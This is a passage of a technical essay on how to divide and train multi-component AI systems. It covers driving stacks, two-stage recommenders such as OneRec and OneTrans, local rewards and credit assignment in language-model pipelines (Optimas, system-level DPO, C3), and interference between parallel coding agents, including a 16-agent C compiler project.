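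Joint training also does not guarantee that the downstream module makes good use of what it receives. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced its planner with each of sixteen hand-written ones. In a closed-loop simulator, the best scored 41.8 out of 100, against 32.0 for UniAD's own planner, though seven of the sixteen did worse than UniAD's. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the best hand-written planner completed the route in 31 of these. It did no better than UniAD's planner against cars that steered towards it, because UniAD's forecasts did not include the turn. Look did not retrain the perception modules, so the experiment does not show that separate training would have been better.

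Many developers now combine the two approaches. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), several recent systems train perception separately, because it has plenty of data and mature methods, and train prediction and planning jointly, where data are scarcer and the benefit is greater. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) keeps the connection to perception but compresses what the planner receives, and found that this made closed-loop driving more robust.

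Companies describe similar compromises. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company's earlier modular approach was much easier to debug, but that human values had proved hard to write into code. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that passes the training signal through every component but still produces explicit lists of objects and road features that engineers can check. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that a separate safety system checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Neither Waymo account compares this design with the same system trained in separate parts.

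## A two-stage recommender: choosing where to cut

Joint training keeps the boundary between two modules but lets the training signal cross it. Engineers can also move the boundary. Recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a person sees next, are a good place to study this because their designers have to divide the work but have a lot of freedom in how they divide it.

### Why engineers divide the work

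A large platform may have billions of items and a fraction of a second to choose among them. According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou handles more than 400,000 requests a second and has to answer each within half a second. The most accurate models take the user and the item together as input, so they must run once for each item. Even at a microsecond per run, scoring a billion items would take almost 17 minutes.

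In a two-stage recommender, several *nominators* each propose a few items from their own *pool*, and a *ranker* chooses among the proposals. A nominator is faster than the ranker but less accurate. It typically describes the user with one list of numbers and each item with another, then scores the item by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Engineers can calculate the items' lists in advance, and fast search methods then find high-scoring items without checking every one. Some companies use more stages. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), by a team at ByteDance, describes three, which cut a catalogue of about a billion items to thousands, then to hundreds, and then put those in order.

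Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, measure such a system by its *regret*, the reward it loses by not recommending the best item. If $r^*$ is the reward of the best item, $\tilde r$ that of the best item nominated and $r$ that of the item the ranker picks, then

$$r^*-r=\underbrace{(r^*-\tilde r)}_{\text{nominator regret}}+\underbrace{(\tilde r-r)}_{\text{ranker regret}}.$$

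Suppose the best video is worth 1, the best one nominated is worth 0.7, and the ranker picks one worth 0.6. The total loss is 0.4, of which the nominators cause 0.3 and the ranker 0.1. A better ranker could recover only the 0.1, because it can choose only from the nominated videos.

### Poor nominators in a good system

Hron and colleagues first tested whether the performance of the parts explains the performance of the whole. In their simulations, every component learned a linear rule from the rewards of earlier recommendations. The ranker used all the features of each item, while each nominator used only a random subset, which made it less accurate. The first set of simulations used artificial data with 5 to 80 features and 10 to 10,000 items, and each ran for 1,000 rounds. The second set used Amazon reviews that a language model had turned into lists of numbers, and each ran for 5,000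 rounds. Here a recommendation earned a point if it matched a correct product category, as about 11 per cent of the possible choices did. The researchers repeated each set-up in both sets with 30 random seeds.

The two-stage systems did much better than single models restricted to the nominators' features. On the Amazon data, nominator regret dominated when there were few nominators, and ranker regret when there were many. The reason is partly probability. If one item in ten is right, ten nominators guessing at random from separate pools will propose at least one right item $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent, of the time. With twenty nominators this rises to 88 per cent. An accurate ranker can then find the right item, even though each nominator is useless by itself. The comparison with single models gave the two-stage systems an advantage, however, since only they had a component that used all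 the features.

### When good predictions lead to bad nominations

In theory, the ranker can safely have its own objective. Hron and colleagues show that if its learning method guarantees low regret even when an adversary picks the options, the guarantee still holds when nominators pick them. They found no such guarantee for two common ways of training nominators. Both train a nominator to predict rewards with the smallest average squared error, using data either on all items or only on the items in its own pool.

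For each method, they constructed cases in which the system keeps losing reward at a steady rate however much data it has, as a system that recommends at random also does. In their simplest example, nominator A has only video 1 in its pool, and nominator B has videos 2 and 3. The nominators see two features of each video.

| Video | Features | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −1) | 0.25 |
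| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | 1 |

Nominator B multiplies the features by weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ and adds the results, so it predicts $-\beta_2$ for video 1, $\beta_1$ for video 2 and $\beta_2$ for video 3. With data on all three videos, the best $\beta_1$ is 0.5. The best $\beta_2$ minimizes

$$(0.25+\beta_2)^2+(1-\beta_2)^2,$$

which gives 0.375. B therefore predicts 0.5 for video 2 and only 0.375 for video 3, and it nominates video 2. The ranker has a third feature that lets it predict every reward exactly, but it can choose only between videos 1 and 2. The system earns 0.5 each time, whereas picking one of the three videos at random would earn 0.58 on average. More data would not help, because B already has the best weights for its training objective.

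The error comes from video 1, which B never has to nominate. If B learns only from its own pool, it sets $\beta_2$ to 1 and correctly nominates video 3. But this method fails in another example, where B has the last three of four videos:

| Video | Features | Average reward | B's prediction, own pool | B's prediction, all videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, −1) | 0.75 | – | – |
| 2 | (0, −1) | 1 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
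| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.875 | −0.06 | −0.29 |

When B is trained on its own pool, it nominates video 3, the worst video, so the best the system can recommend is video 1. Data on video 1 would have helped B, because videos 1 and 2 look the same to it and both earn high rewards. As with the depth estimator, a module's average error does not show whether it is accurate where the downstream module depends on it.

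Hron and colleagues also prove a version for systems that learn only from the rewards of items they recommend. They describe the pools in these constructions as essentially adversarial, so the result does not show how often real systems fail this way. The proof covers only linear models.

### Moving the boundary

Both failures disappear if the engineer divides the videos differently and leaves the training method alone. In the first example, with nominators trained on all three videos, the possible divisions give these results:

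| Pools | Videos nominated | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| {1} and {2, 3} | 1 and 2 | 0.5 |
| {2} and {1, 3} | 2 and 3 | 1 |
| {3} and {1, 2} | 3 and 2 | 1 |

The nominators use the same weights in every row. These weights wrongly rank video 2 above video 3, but the error matters only when both videos are in the same pool. In the second example, moving video 3 to A's pool lets the system find the best video with either training method.

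The strength of a cross-module externality therefore depends partly on where the system is divided. The same prediction errors reduce the system's reward to half of what is possible under one division and don't reduce it at all under the others. The walls in Simon's building were already in place, but the designer of a recommender can optimize the division along with the rest of the system.

Choosing pools by hand is difficult with many items, so Hron and colleagues propose learning them with a *mixture of experts*. Each nominator is an expert, and a *gate* assigns it a weight $p_n$ for each combination of user and item. If expert $n$ predicts $\hat r_n$ and the actual reward is $r$, training maximizes the average of

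$$\log\sum_n p_n\exp\left(-\frac{(r-\hat r_n)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly an expert's credit falls as its error grows. Suppose two experts start with equal weights, the reward is 1, they predict 0.9 and 0.2, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The first expert then gets 78 per cent of the credit and the second 22 per cent. Training moves the gate's weights towards these shares and uses the same shares to decide how much the example counts in each expert's own learning. Over many examples, the experts specialize in different items. The nominators still learn to predict rewards, but they now train together, and the gate's weights act as a soft division into pools.

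Engineers can use the gate only during training and then turn its weights into fixed pools, which lets them keep their existing system. They can also keep the gate permanently, which requires changing the system but may give better recommendations.

Hron and colleagues compared pools learned by a permanent gate with randomly assigned pools, using the same model with 10 and 20 nominators on a 100-item version of the Amazon data. They measured precision, the share of the top five recommendations that were right, and recall, the share of right answers that appeared in the top five. On 50,000 test cases, the learned pools did better on both measures for most model designs and training-set sizes. The paper plots the gains as curves but gives no overall figure. The learned pools sometimes did worse with only 100 training examples per item or with very detailed item descriptions, apparently because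 the model overfitted. The test used recorded data, and it does not show whether learned pools would beat pools chosen by an experienced engineer.

### Replacing the stages with one model

Some companies have since tried to remove the boundary. In *OneRec*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced Kuaishou's separate stages with a single generative model and reported a 1.6 per cent rise in watch time. The system gives every video three codes, from coarse to fine. The model takes in a user's history and generates the codes of a recommended video one at a time, much as a language model generates words. It does not score videos one by one, so it avoids the computation that made nominators necessary.

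Kuaishou's later technical report says that more than half of the old system's serving resources went on communication and storage, and that the new system's running costs are 10.6 per cent of the old one's. In a week-long live test on 5 per cent of traffic, the generative model alone changed the time people spent in the main app by 0.01 per cent and in the lighter version by 0.06 per cent. The company considers 0.1 per cent significant, so the model matched the old system but did not beat it. Time spent rose by 0.54 and 1.24 per cent when a separate reward model chose among the generated videos. The better version therefore still uses one model to propose videos and another to select from them.

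A single model also needs an objective that covers everything the stages used to handle. Without the usual filters, OneRec showed more clips from viral content farms. The team reduced the reward for these clips once their share passed a set level, which cut their exposure by 9.59 per cent and left watch time stable. Someone still had to notice the harm and decide how large the penalty should be.

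The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a harm that remains, a drop in views of cold-start videos, which are new and have little viewing history. In the main test of this version, the model handled only part of the test group's traffic, and time spent in the two apps rose by a further 0.467 and 0.741 per cent over the first version. In a separate group, with 1 per cent of traffic, the new model handled every request. Likes, follows, comments and shares in that group rose by 12.8 to 31.0 per cent, depending on the measure and the app, but views of cold-start videos fell by 44.7 per cent in the main app and 36.7 per cent in the lighter one. This could hurt the system later, since a video that nobody sees produces no data about who would like it.

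### Keeping the stages but moving the cut

ByteDance kept its three stages but moved the division between them. In *OneTrans-V2*, all three stages share the part of the model that processes the user's history, and each has its own part for handling candidates. *OneTrans-V2* argues against OneRec's approach on the grounds that later stages rely on detailed information about each candidate and that removing it can substantially reduce quality, but the paper does not test OneRec itself.

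The paper compared joint and separate training with the same architecture, number of parameters and data. Joint training made the first stage's top guess correct 15.4 per cent more often, in relative terms, and improved the click-ranking scores of the other two stages by about 0.3 per cent. When the first stage could use the shared part but its training signal could not change that part, the first stage gained only 7.6 per cent and the others about 0.2 per cent. The coupling therefore helped both the first stage and the other two.

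The two later stages can still rank items differently, in which case the faster one may discard items that the slower one would have put at the top. ByteDance therefore gave the faster stage an extra local objective, to imitate the slower one's scores, without letting this objective affect the slower stage. Together with joint training, this raised the overlap between the two stages' top ten items by 31.4 per cent.

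ByteDance also merged three separate nominators, for purchases, the discovery of new categories and advertising, into one model that engineers can steer towards any of these goals. In a live test, the merged model outperformed each old nominator on the measure used for that nominator. This seems to conflict with Hron and colleagues' finding that specialization helps, but their nominators were much simpler, so covering fewer items helped each one more. The merged model also received the traffic of all three nominators in the test, and the paper warns that its lead over any one of them does not measure the gain to the whole system.

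In the full live test, sales per user rose by 9.74 per cent, and the same hardware handled 3.2 times as many requests. The new model did 2.4 times as much arithmetic per request as the old stages combined, so the rise in sales reflects a larger model as well as a different division of the task.

A company with one powerful model may still have to split the task to respond quickly enough. *OneLatent* (2026) describes an advertising system at Kuaishou in which a large model prepares candidates in the background after users act, and the live system retrieves the stored results. In a seven-day test, advertising spending rose by 5.2 per cent.

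### Who has checked the results

All these live results come from the companies that built the systems, and nobody appears to have checked them independently. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) repeats Kuaishou's figure for running costs without testing it. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) accompanies a release of models, data, training code and a benchmark with eight tasks, but it comes from the OneRec team. *MiniOneRec* (2025), an open-source framework, compares this kind of model with other recommenders on public datasets. Outsiders can use these releases to test the general method, but not to check whether it increased viewing or cut costs at Kuaishou.

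Access to a company's records would not fully solve this problem. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) tests whether one model can replace separate models for generating and scoring complete lists of recommendations. It notes that the records contain outcomes only for the lists users saw, so its offline test relies on a reward model to score new lists. An independent evaluator would need to run a live experiment on the platform to find out how people would respond to those lists.

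## Language-model pipelines: learning a local reward for each component

ByteDance could train its recommender stages together because they share part of one neural network. Many newer systems instead connect language models, search tools and other programs that exchange text. Backpropagation cannot pass gradients through a written message or a choice between two models, so these systems need another way to give each component feedback. One approach learns a local objective for each component from the results of the whole system.

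*Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, defines a *compound AI system* as one that uses several interacting components to perform AI tasks. In *Optimas*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) built one with five components for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. Four components use the language model GPT-4o-mini, each with a prompt for a different task: rewriting the question, extracting information, writing a hint and writing the answer. The fifth is a retriever, which fetches an adjustable number of text passages. The global objective is an F1 score, which rises when the answer contains the right words and falls when it contains extra ones. The hint has no obvious local objective, because a clear and accurate hint may still not help the component that writes the answer.

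### How Optimas learns a local reward

Optimas gives each component a *local reward function*, $r_k(x_k,y_k)$, which scores the output $y_k$ of component $k$ for the input $x_k$. The function should satisfy a condition that Wu and colleagues call local-global alignment. For any input and any two possible outputs $y$ and $y'$,

$$r_k(x_k,y)\ge r_k(x_k,y')\;\Rightarrow\;\mathbb{E}[R\mid y]\ge\mathbb{E}[R\mid y'].$$

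$R$ is the global reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the randomness in the downstream components, whose prompts and settings stay fixed. The condition resembles Wolpert and Tumer's requirement that a reward be factored, except that the downstream components can respond to the new output.

The method works as follows:

1. Run the system as far as component $k$ and sample two different outputs for the same input.
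2. Run the rest of the system several times from each output. The output with the higher average global reward becomes the preferred one of the pair.
3. Train the local reward function to give preferred outputs higher scores.
4. Pick a component at random and change it to raise its local reward.
5. Test the changed system on a small validation set. If the global reward has risen, keep the change, collect some new pairs and refit the local reward functions. Otherwise, undo the change.

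Suppose the first component rewrites a question in two ways. After the first version, the rest of the system scores 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8 in three runs, and after the second it scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. The first version is therefore the preferred output, $y^+$, and the second the rejected one, $y^-$. Training minimizes the average of

$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r_k(x_k,y^+)-r_k(x_k,y^-)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

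If the function gives the preferred version a score of 2 and the other a score of 1, the loss is 0.31. Swapping the scores raises the loss to 1.31. After training, the function can score new outputs without running the rest of the system, which saves a lot of computation when there are many candidates to compare.

All the local reward functions in a system share one language model, with a separate output layer for each component. How Optimas raises a local reward depends on what it can change. For a prompt, it generates a few alternatives and keeps the one with the highest average local reward. For a model with trainable weights, it uses reinforcement learning. For a choice of model or a numerical setting, it favours options with higher local rewards. Each change is small, because a local reward function is reliable only for outputs similar to those it learned from.

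### Results on five tasks

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems, each with its own task. The table gives scores out of 100, where higher is better. DSPy is a framework that improves prompts by testing new instructions.

| Task | Test cases | Unoptimized | DSPy | Best result without Optimas | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: predict a shopper's next item | 99 | 21.2 | 18.2 | 21.9 (REINFORCE) | 24.2 |
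| PubMedQA: answer medical questions | 500 | 57.5 | 60.3 | 67.9 (LLMSelector) | 69.1 |
| STaRK-Prime: search biomedical data | 96 | 40.7 | 41.4 | 41.4 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA: combine facts from documents | 100 | 33.8 | 44.9 | 44.9 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| BigCodeBench: write working code | 70 | 36.7 | 33.8 | 36.7 (unoptimized) | 38.9 |

Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems. The abstract of *Optimas* gives an average improvement of 11.92 per cent over "strong baselines", but the baseline is not always the best competing result. For Amazon it is the unoptimized system, which scored lower than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning method. For BigCodeBench it is TextGrad, another prompt optimizer, which scored lower than the unoptimized system. The gains over the best competing result for each system are 10.7, 1.8, 22.1, 12.4 and 6.1 per cent, an average of about 10.6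 per cent.

Most of the test sets are small. Optimas's lead on BigCodeBench is fewer than two of the 70 tasks. Its smallest gain is on the largest set, PubMedQA, over a method that only chooses which language model each component uses. However, that method needed about 2,800 runs of the whole system, compared with about 520 for Optimas.

DSPy raised the HotpotQA score from 33.8 to 44.9 and lowered the Amazon score from 21.2 to 18.2. The Amazon drop doesn't show that optimizing a component by itself harms later ones, because DSPy changed only the last component's prompt in that system. The drop is also only three of 99 cases. Wu and colleagues restricted DSPy to rewriting instructions, without the worked examples it can normally add to a prompt, so these scores may understate what it can do.

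For comparison, Wu and colleagues also used their preference pairs for hierarchical behaviour cloning, rewarding each component for producing text similar in meaning to the preferred output. With this local objective, the score fell from 33.8 to 21.2 on HotpotQA and from 36.7 to 27.8 on BigCodeBench. Similarity to a good output is apparently a poor predictor of whether the next component can use a component's output.

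On validation pairs, the learned local rewards scored the better output higher 78 per cent of the time on average, ranging from 65 per cent on PubMedQA to 91 per cent on BigCodeBench. The language model GPT-4o, given 20 examples and asked to score the same outputs, was right 49.5 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The value of an intermediate output depends on how later components use it, which may be hard to judge from the text alone. In tests on two components, more accurate local rewards tended to produce larger gains in the global reward.

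Even so, the learned rewards ranked more than a fifth of the pairs wrongly, and the alignment condition requires every pair to be ranked correctly. In the HotpotQA system, for example, raising the number of retrieved passages from one to three increased the retriever's local reward from 0.42 to 0.57 but lowered the global reward from 0.340 to 0.333. The local reward was highest at five passages and the global reward at ten. Choosing five instead of ten would have lowered the global reward by only about 0.005. Some of these differences may be due to chance because there were so few questions.

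A local reward can also match the global objective too well. The reward for the component that writes HotpotQA answers favoured short answers, and the optimized prompt limited their length. The limit raises the F1 score, which penalizes extra words, but a user might prefer a fuller answer.

### Rewards that agree on each input but not on average

The alignment condition compares two outputs for the same input, whereas a new prompt changes the outputs for every input. Suppose a new prompt has these effects on two equally common questions:

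| | Change in local reward | Change in global reward |
|---|---|---|
| First question | +10 | +0.1 |
| Second question | −1 | −0.9 |
| Average | +4.5 | −0.4 |

The local and global rewards rise or fall together on each question, as the condition requires, but their averages move in opposite directions. The paper's proof that a higher average local reward cannot lower the average global reward does not cover this case, because it assumes that a higher average means a higher reward on almost every input.

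The problem would not arise if differences in local reward were proportional to differences in expected global reward. Wu and colleagues show that their ranking loss produces such a reward in an ideal case where the chance of preferring an output depends in a particular way on the size of its advantage. In practice, Optimas always prefers the output with the higher estimated average global reward, so the preference data don't include how much better that output was. The validation check can catch some of the resulting mistakes, though it uses only 20 examples.

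### Agreeing on the worse format

Wu and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, Optimas reaches a *component-wise optimum*, where changing any single component alone can't improve the system. They acknowledge that this may not be the best arrangement for the system.

For example, suppose an extractor lists the medicines in a patient's notes, and a checker looks for dangerous doses. The extractor can write its list in sentences or as a table, and the checker's prompt can tell it to expect sentences or a table. The table below gives the percentage of cases the system gets right for each combination.

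| | Checker expects sentences | Checker expects a table |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor writes sentences | 60 | 20 |
| Extractor writes a table | 20 | 80 |

If both components start with sentences, changing either one lowers the score from 60 to 20. A perfect local reward for the extractor ranks sentences above tables, because the checker is set up for sentences. A perfect local reward for the checker also favours its current prompt. Even if Optimas tried one of the changes, the validation check would reject it. The system therefore stays at 60, and more data would not help, because each component's current setting is already the best one given the other.

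An engineer who changed both components at once would reach 80. But with five components and ten alternatives for each, there are 1,000 ways to change two components at once, compared with 50 single changes. It would take fewer tests to first introduce a checker that accepts both formats, since the extractor could then switch without another change to the checker. But Optimas keeps only changes that raise the global reward. If the more flexible checker still scored 60 with sentences, Optimas would reject it, and the extractor would never switch to the table.

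Ilin and Richtárik (2026), in *Local Work, Global Progress*, call such arrangements single-block traps and give a condition that rules them out. Let $D_b(x)$ be the largest improvement that agent $b$ could make alone to the current solution $x$, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap between that solution and the best one. There must be some $\mu>0$ for which

$$\sum_b D_b(x)\ge\mu\,\Delta(x)$$

at every solution the agents reach. When the number of possible solutions is finite, such a $\mu$ exists exactly if every solution that no agent can improve alone is already the best. The extractor and checker fail the test, because neither can improve on 60 alone and the gap is 20.

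Ilin and Richtárik tested language-model agents that planned routes for robots, with each agent controlling several of them. In every recorded round, the improvements agents could make individually added up to at least 0.43 of the remaining gap, so the agents were never stuck with a plan that no single agent could improve. They still needed information about one another, because an agent whose plan is rejected for a collision can't tell from the rejection which other route to try. Ilin and Richtárik therefore added a correction to each agent's local objective to account for collisions with other agents' robots. Three agents found collision-free plans in every run with the correction, but rarely without it.

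### Why a local reward expires

The extractor's local reward is correct only while the checker is designed for sentences. If an engineer replaces the checker with one designed for tables, the extractor should write a table, but the old reward function still scores sentences higher. The more effectively the extractor optimizes this reward, the more reliably it uses the wrong format. The robot's exit rewards failed in the same way when the goal moved.

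A different problem arises if another program starts to shorten the patient's notes before the extractor reads them. The reward function then has to score outputs for a kind of input it was not trained on, so the old scores may no longer be reliable, even though the extractor and checker have not changed.

Optimas deals with both problems by refitting the reward functions on a small batch of new pairs after each accepted change. It mixes in older pairs to keep training stable, although a change to another component may have reversed which output in an older pair is better. On the Amazon task, where the system has only three components, the initial pairs took 120 runs, the refits took 100 and the validation checks took about 93, so refitting used almost a third of the runs.

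Training components one at a time can produce a worse system than training them together, even when they all optimize the global reward. In *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System*, Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents that store facts from long conversations, summarize a user's preferences and retrieve what is needed to answer a question. When they trained each agent separately until its reward stopped rising and then combined the agents, the system answered fewer questions correctly than one whose agents had trained together.

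The joint method rewards each agent for its own task and adds a share of the global reward. The share is larger when the agent's local reward and the global reward rank a set of runs in a similar order. On one benchmark, the system answered 64 to 70 per cent of questions correctly with a Qwen model, depending on the length of the conversation, compared with 59 to 60 per cent for the best earlier method. However, an agent whose local reward is a poor guide to the global result receives the smallest share, although it probably needs that correction most. Similar rankings also don't show that the agent caused the global result. If the first agent fails to store a fact, the retrieval agent cannot find it, so the retrieval score and the global score both fall because of the first agent's mistake.

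### Preferences over whole outputs

An engineer can also train the components together without giving each a local reward. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from people's preferences between finished results. In its example, a user asks for three pictures of a cat getting progressively angrier. GPT-4 writes three captions and the image generator DALL-E draws them. In one attempt, the captions described increasing anger and each picture matched its caption, but the pictures did not show a clear progression.

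Their method extends direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely, compared with a copy of the original model. In a system where one component writes $y$ and a second uses it to produce $z$, the probability of both outputs is a product:

$$p(y,z\mid x)=p_1(y\mid x)\,p_2(z\mid x,y).$$

The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term for each component. System-level DPO therefore minimizes the average of

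$$-\log\sigma\bigl(\beta(\Delta_1+\Delta_2)\bigr),$$

where $\Delta_i$ measures how far training has moved component $i$ towards its output in the preferred result and away from its output in the rejected one, and $\beta$ is a fixed number. Each component can learn from its own term, so the training signal does not have to pass through the text between them.

Nobody has to decide which component made the preferred result better, but this makes individual comparisons misleading. If one set of pictures wins because of its captions even though it is drawn worse, training makes both the captions and the drawing style more likely. The method relies on other comparisons to correct such errors.

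In an experiment with a Llama language model and the image generator Stable Diffusion, the system put the pictures in the right order 32 per cent of the time before training. Training only the language model raised this to 65 per cent, training only the image generator to 38, and training both to 73. Training both gained 41 points, close to the 39-point sum of the separate gains, and most of the benefit came from better captions. Wang and colleagues used the same automatic scorer to label the training pairs and to test the results, and did not ask people to judge the pictures.

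Their second system had two small language models, one to draft an answer and one to improve it. A GPT-4 judge compared the system's answers with the preferred answers from an existing dataset. The system won 12.8 per cent of the time without training, 16.6 per cent after each model had trained separately with DPO, and 19.8 per cent after joint training. With 193 test questions, the jointly trained system won on about six more than the separately trained one.

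Wang and colleagues prove that their method matches the preferences perfectly under ideal conditions, including unlimited data in which every combination of component outputs can occur. Suppose the extractor and checker each used the table format in one run out of ten, independently of each other. Both would use it in only one run out of a hundred. In another 18, only one of them would use it, and the system would do badly. Limited training data might then contain plenty of evidence against tables and almost no examples of both components using them, the arrangement that scores 80.

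### Replaying a run with a different message

Optimas runs the rest of the system to compare outputs, then trains a function to predict such comparisons. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, skip the prediction and train each agent directly on the results of the reruns. Their method, C3, returns to the point in a recorded run where an agent wrote a message. It samples several alternative messages from the same agent, runs all the later agents to the end for each one, and compares the average rewards. An alternative's credit is

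$$\hat A_j=\hat Q_j-b_{-j},$$

where $\hat Q_j$ is its average reward and $b_{-j}$ is the average for the other alternatives. If one plan for a maths problem leads to a correct answer in three runs out of four and another plan in one out of four, the first gets a credit of 0.5 and the second −0.5. The difference reward makes a similar comparison, but with a fixed default action.

Chen and colleagues tested C3 on a two-agent team, in which one agent plans the solution to a maths problem and the other writes it out. C3 ranked alternative messages using four reruns per message. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference set of 16 reruns, nearly as high as the 0.73 for a separate set of 16. The correlation for a learned critic was only 0.29, and training it on up to four times as much data did not close the gap. The critic was not an Optimas reward function, but both have to predict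 from a message how the rest of the system will perform.

The team solved 82.8 per cent of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark when trained with C3, 74.5 per cent when both agents received the same score for the whole run, and 69.3 per cent when trained with a learned critic. On the easier GSM8K problems, C3 and the shared score both reached 93.4 per cent. These tests limited answers to 512 tokens, or pieces of words. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 raised the average score on four benchmarks by 2.3 points over the untrained team, compared with 1.2 for the critic, but Chen and colleagues trained only one model for each method.

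Credit is harder to measure in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the reruns for the first agent's messages into two halves and checked whether both ranked the messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.16 with three and 0.01 with ten. In the chain of ten, the first agent's alternatives led to almost equally good results, so chance differences between reruns hid any real ones. More reruns would reduce this noise, but they require many more messages in longer chains. With four alternatives per agent and four reruns for each, assigning credit once to every agent takes 24 messages in a chain of two and 760 in a chain of ten. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) also describes the computation these reruns require as the method's main limitation.

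*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a comparison that needs less computation. One agent thinks through a problem and another solves it, then the solver answers again without the first agent's message. The first agent's credit depends on the difference between the two results. With one training algorithm, this method raised MATH500 scores by 1.0 to 2.2 points over a shared reward on four models. With another, it lowered one model's score from 87.0 to 84.4. Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences this small may be due to chance.

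Removing a message can also distort its credit. A solver that has learned to rely on a plan may do badly without one, so even a poor plan appears valuable. Chen and colleagues show that this distortion adds the same amount to the credit of every message the agent might have written at that point, so the ranking of those messages stays correct, but comparisons between agents can be wrong. C3 avoids this error by replacing the message with another the same agent could have written.

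To replay a run accurately, a system must record everything that affects the later agents, including search results, stored memories and decisions about which agent acts next. It can draw random events again, but this adds noise. If an agent has changed an outside database that the system cannot restore, returning to the earlier text does not undo the change, and a second run may start from a different situation.

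## Coding agents in one codebase: when parallel work interferes

The components of a pipeline affect one another through the messages they pass on, and coding agents that work in parallel also do so through the program they are writing. A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files, run commands and test the results. When several agents work on one *codebase*, the collection of files that makes up a program, each usually has its own task, such as adding a feature or fixing a bug. An agent's local objective is to finish its task, and the global objective is a program in which everything works.

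Engineers often give each agent a private copy of the codebase and *merge* the changes later. Git, the usual tool, compares the copies line by line. If two agents changed the same lines differently, Git reports a conflict, and somebody has to decide what to keep. If they changed different parts, Git combines the changes without checking whether the program still works.

### Clean merges and broken programs

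Suppose an online shop's program has a function that calculates the delivery charge from a parcel's weight in kilograms. One agent, working in its own copy of the code, changes the function to take grams and updates every call to it. In another copy, a second agent adds a page for gift orders that passes the weight in kilograms. Both copies pass their tests, and they merge without conflict because the agents edited different files. But the merged program charges for a 2-kilogram gift as if it weighed 2 grams.

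Research on merging distinguishes textual, syntactic, build and semantic interference, according to *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026). Textual interference causes a conflict that Git reports. Syntactic interference leaves a file that is no longer valid code. Build interference leaves a program that no longer compiles, for instance because one agent deleted a function that another had started to use. The wrong delivery charge is semantic interference, because the program runs but does the wrong thing.

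Textual conflicts are the easiest to count. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4 per cent of AI agents' pull requests (proposals to add a set of changes to a codebase) overlapped in time with others. It then replayed the merges of 747 pairs. Git reported a conflict in 19.8 per cent of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7 per cent of pairs from different kinds. These figures leave out cases like the delivery charge because the replay did not run the merged programs.

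### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Three developers have described large projects in which many agents worked on one codebase. All three were writing about tools that their own companies sell, and none mentioned repeating the project with a single agent for comparison.

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that they wrote 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux, though it still relies on an existing compiler for one part of the start-up code on ordinary PCs.

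Each agent worked in its own copy of the code. It claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared folder, did the work, merged in the other agents' changes, pushed its own and deleted the file. If two agents claimed the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. Carlini did not use a coordinating agent or give the agents any other way to communicate. Merge conflicts were frequent, but he reports that the agents could resolve them.

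The work divided easily while many separate tests were failing, because each agent could pick a different one. If $g_i$ is 1 when test $i$ passes and 0 when it fails, the compiler's score is $g_1+\dots+g_n$. This is close to a separable objective as long as fixing one test rarely affects another. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small open-source program, such as SQLite or Lua, to compile.

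Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and got stuck. The kernel works only if the compiler handles all its files correctly, so the score is closer to a product:

$$G=g_1\times g_2\times\dots\times g_n.$$

When several files are wrong, correcting only one leaves $G$ at zero. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents did no better than one.

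Carlini made the task divisible again with GCC, an established compiler that already handles the kernel. A new test compiled most of the files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could switch some of those files to GCC to narrow down the cause. In the formula, using GCC sets most of the factors to 1, so the result depends only on the remaining files.

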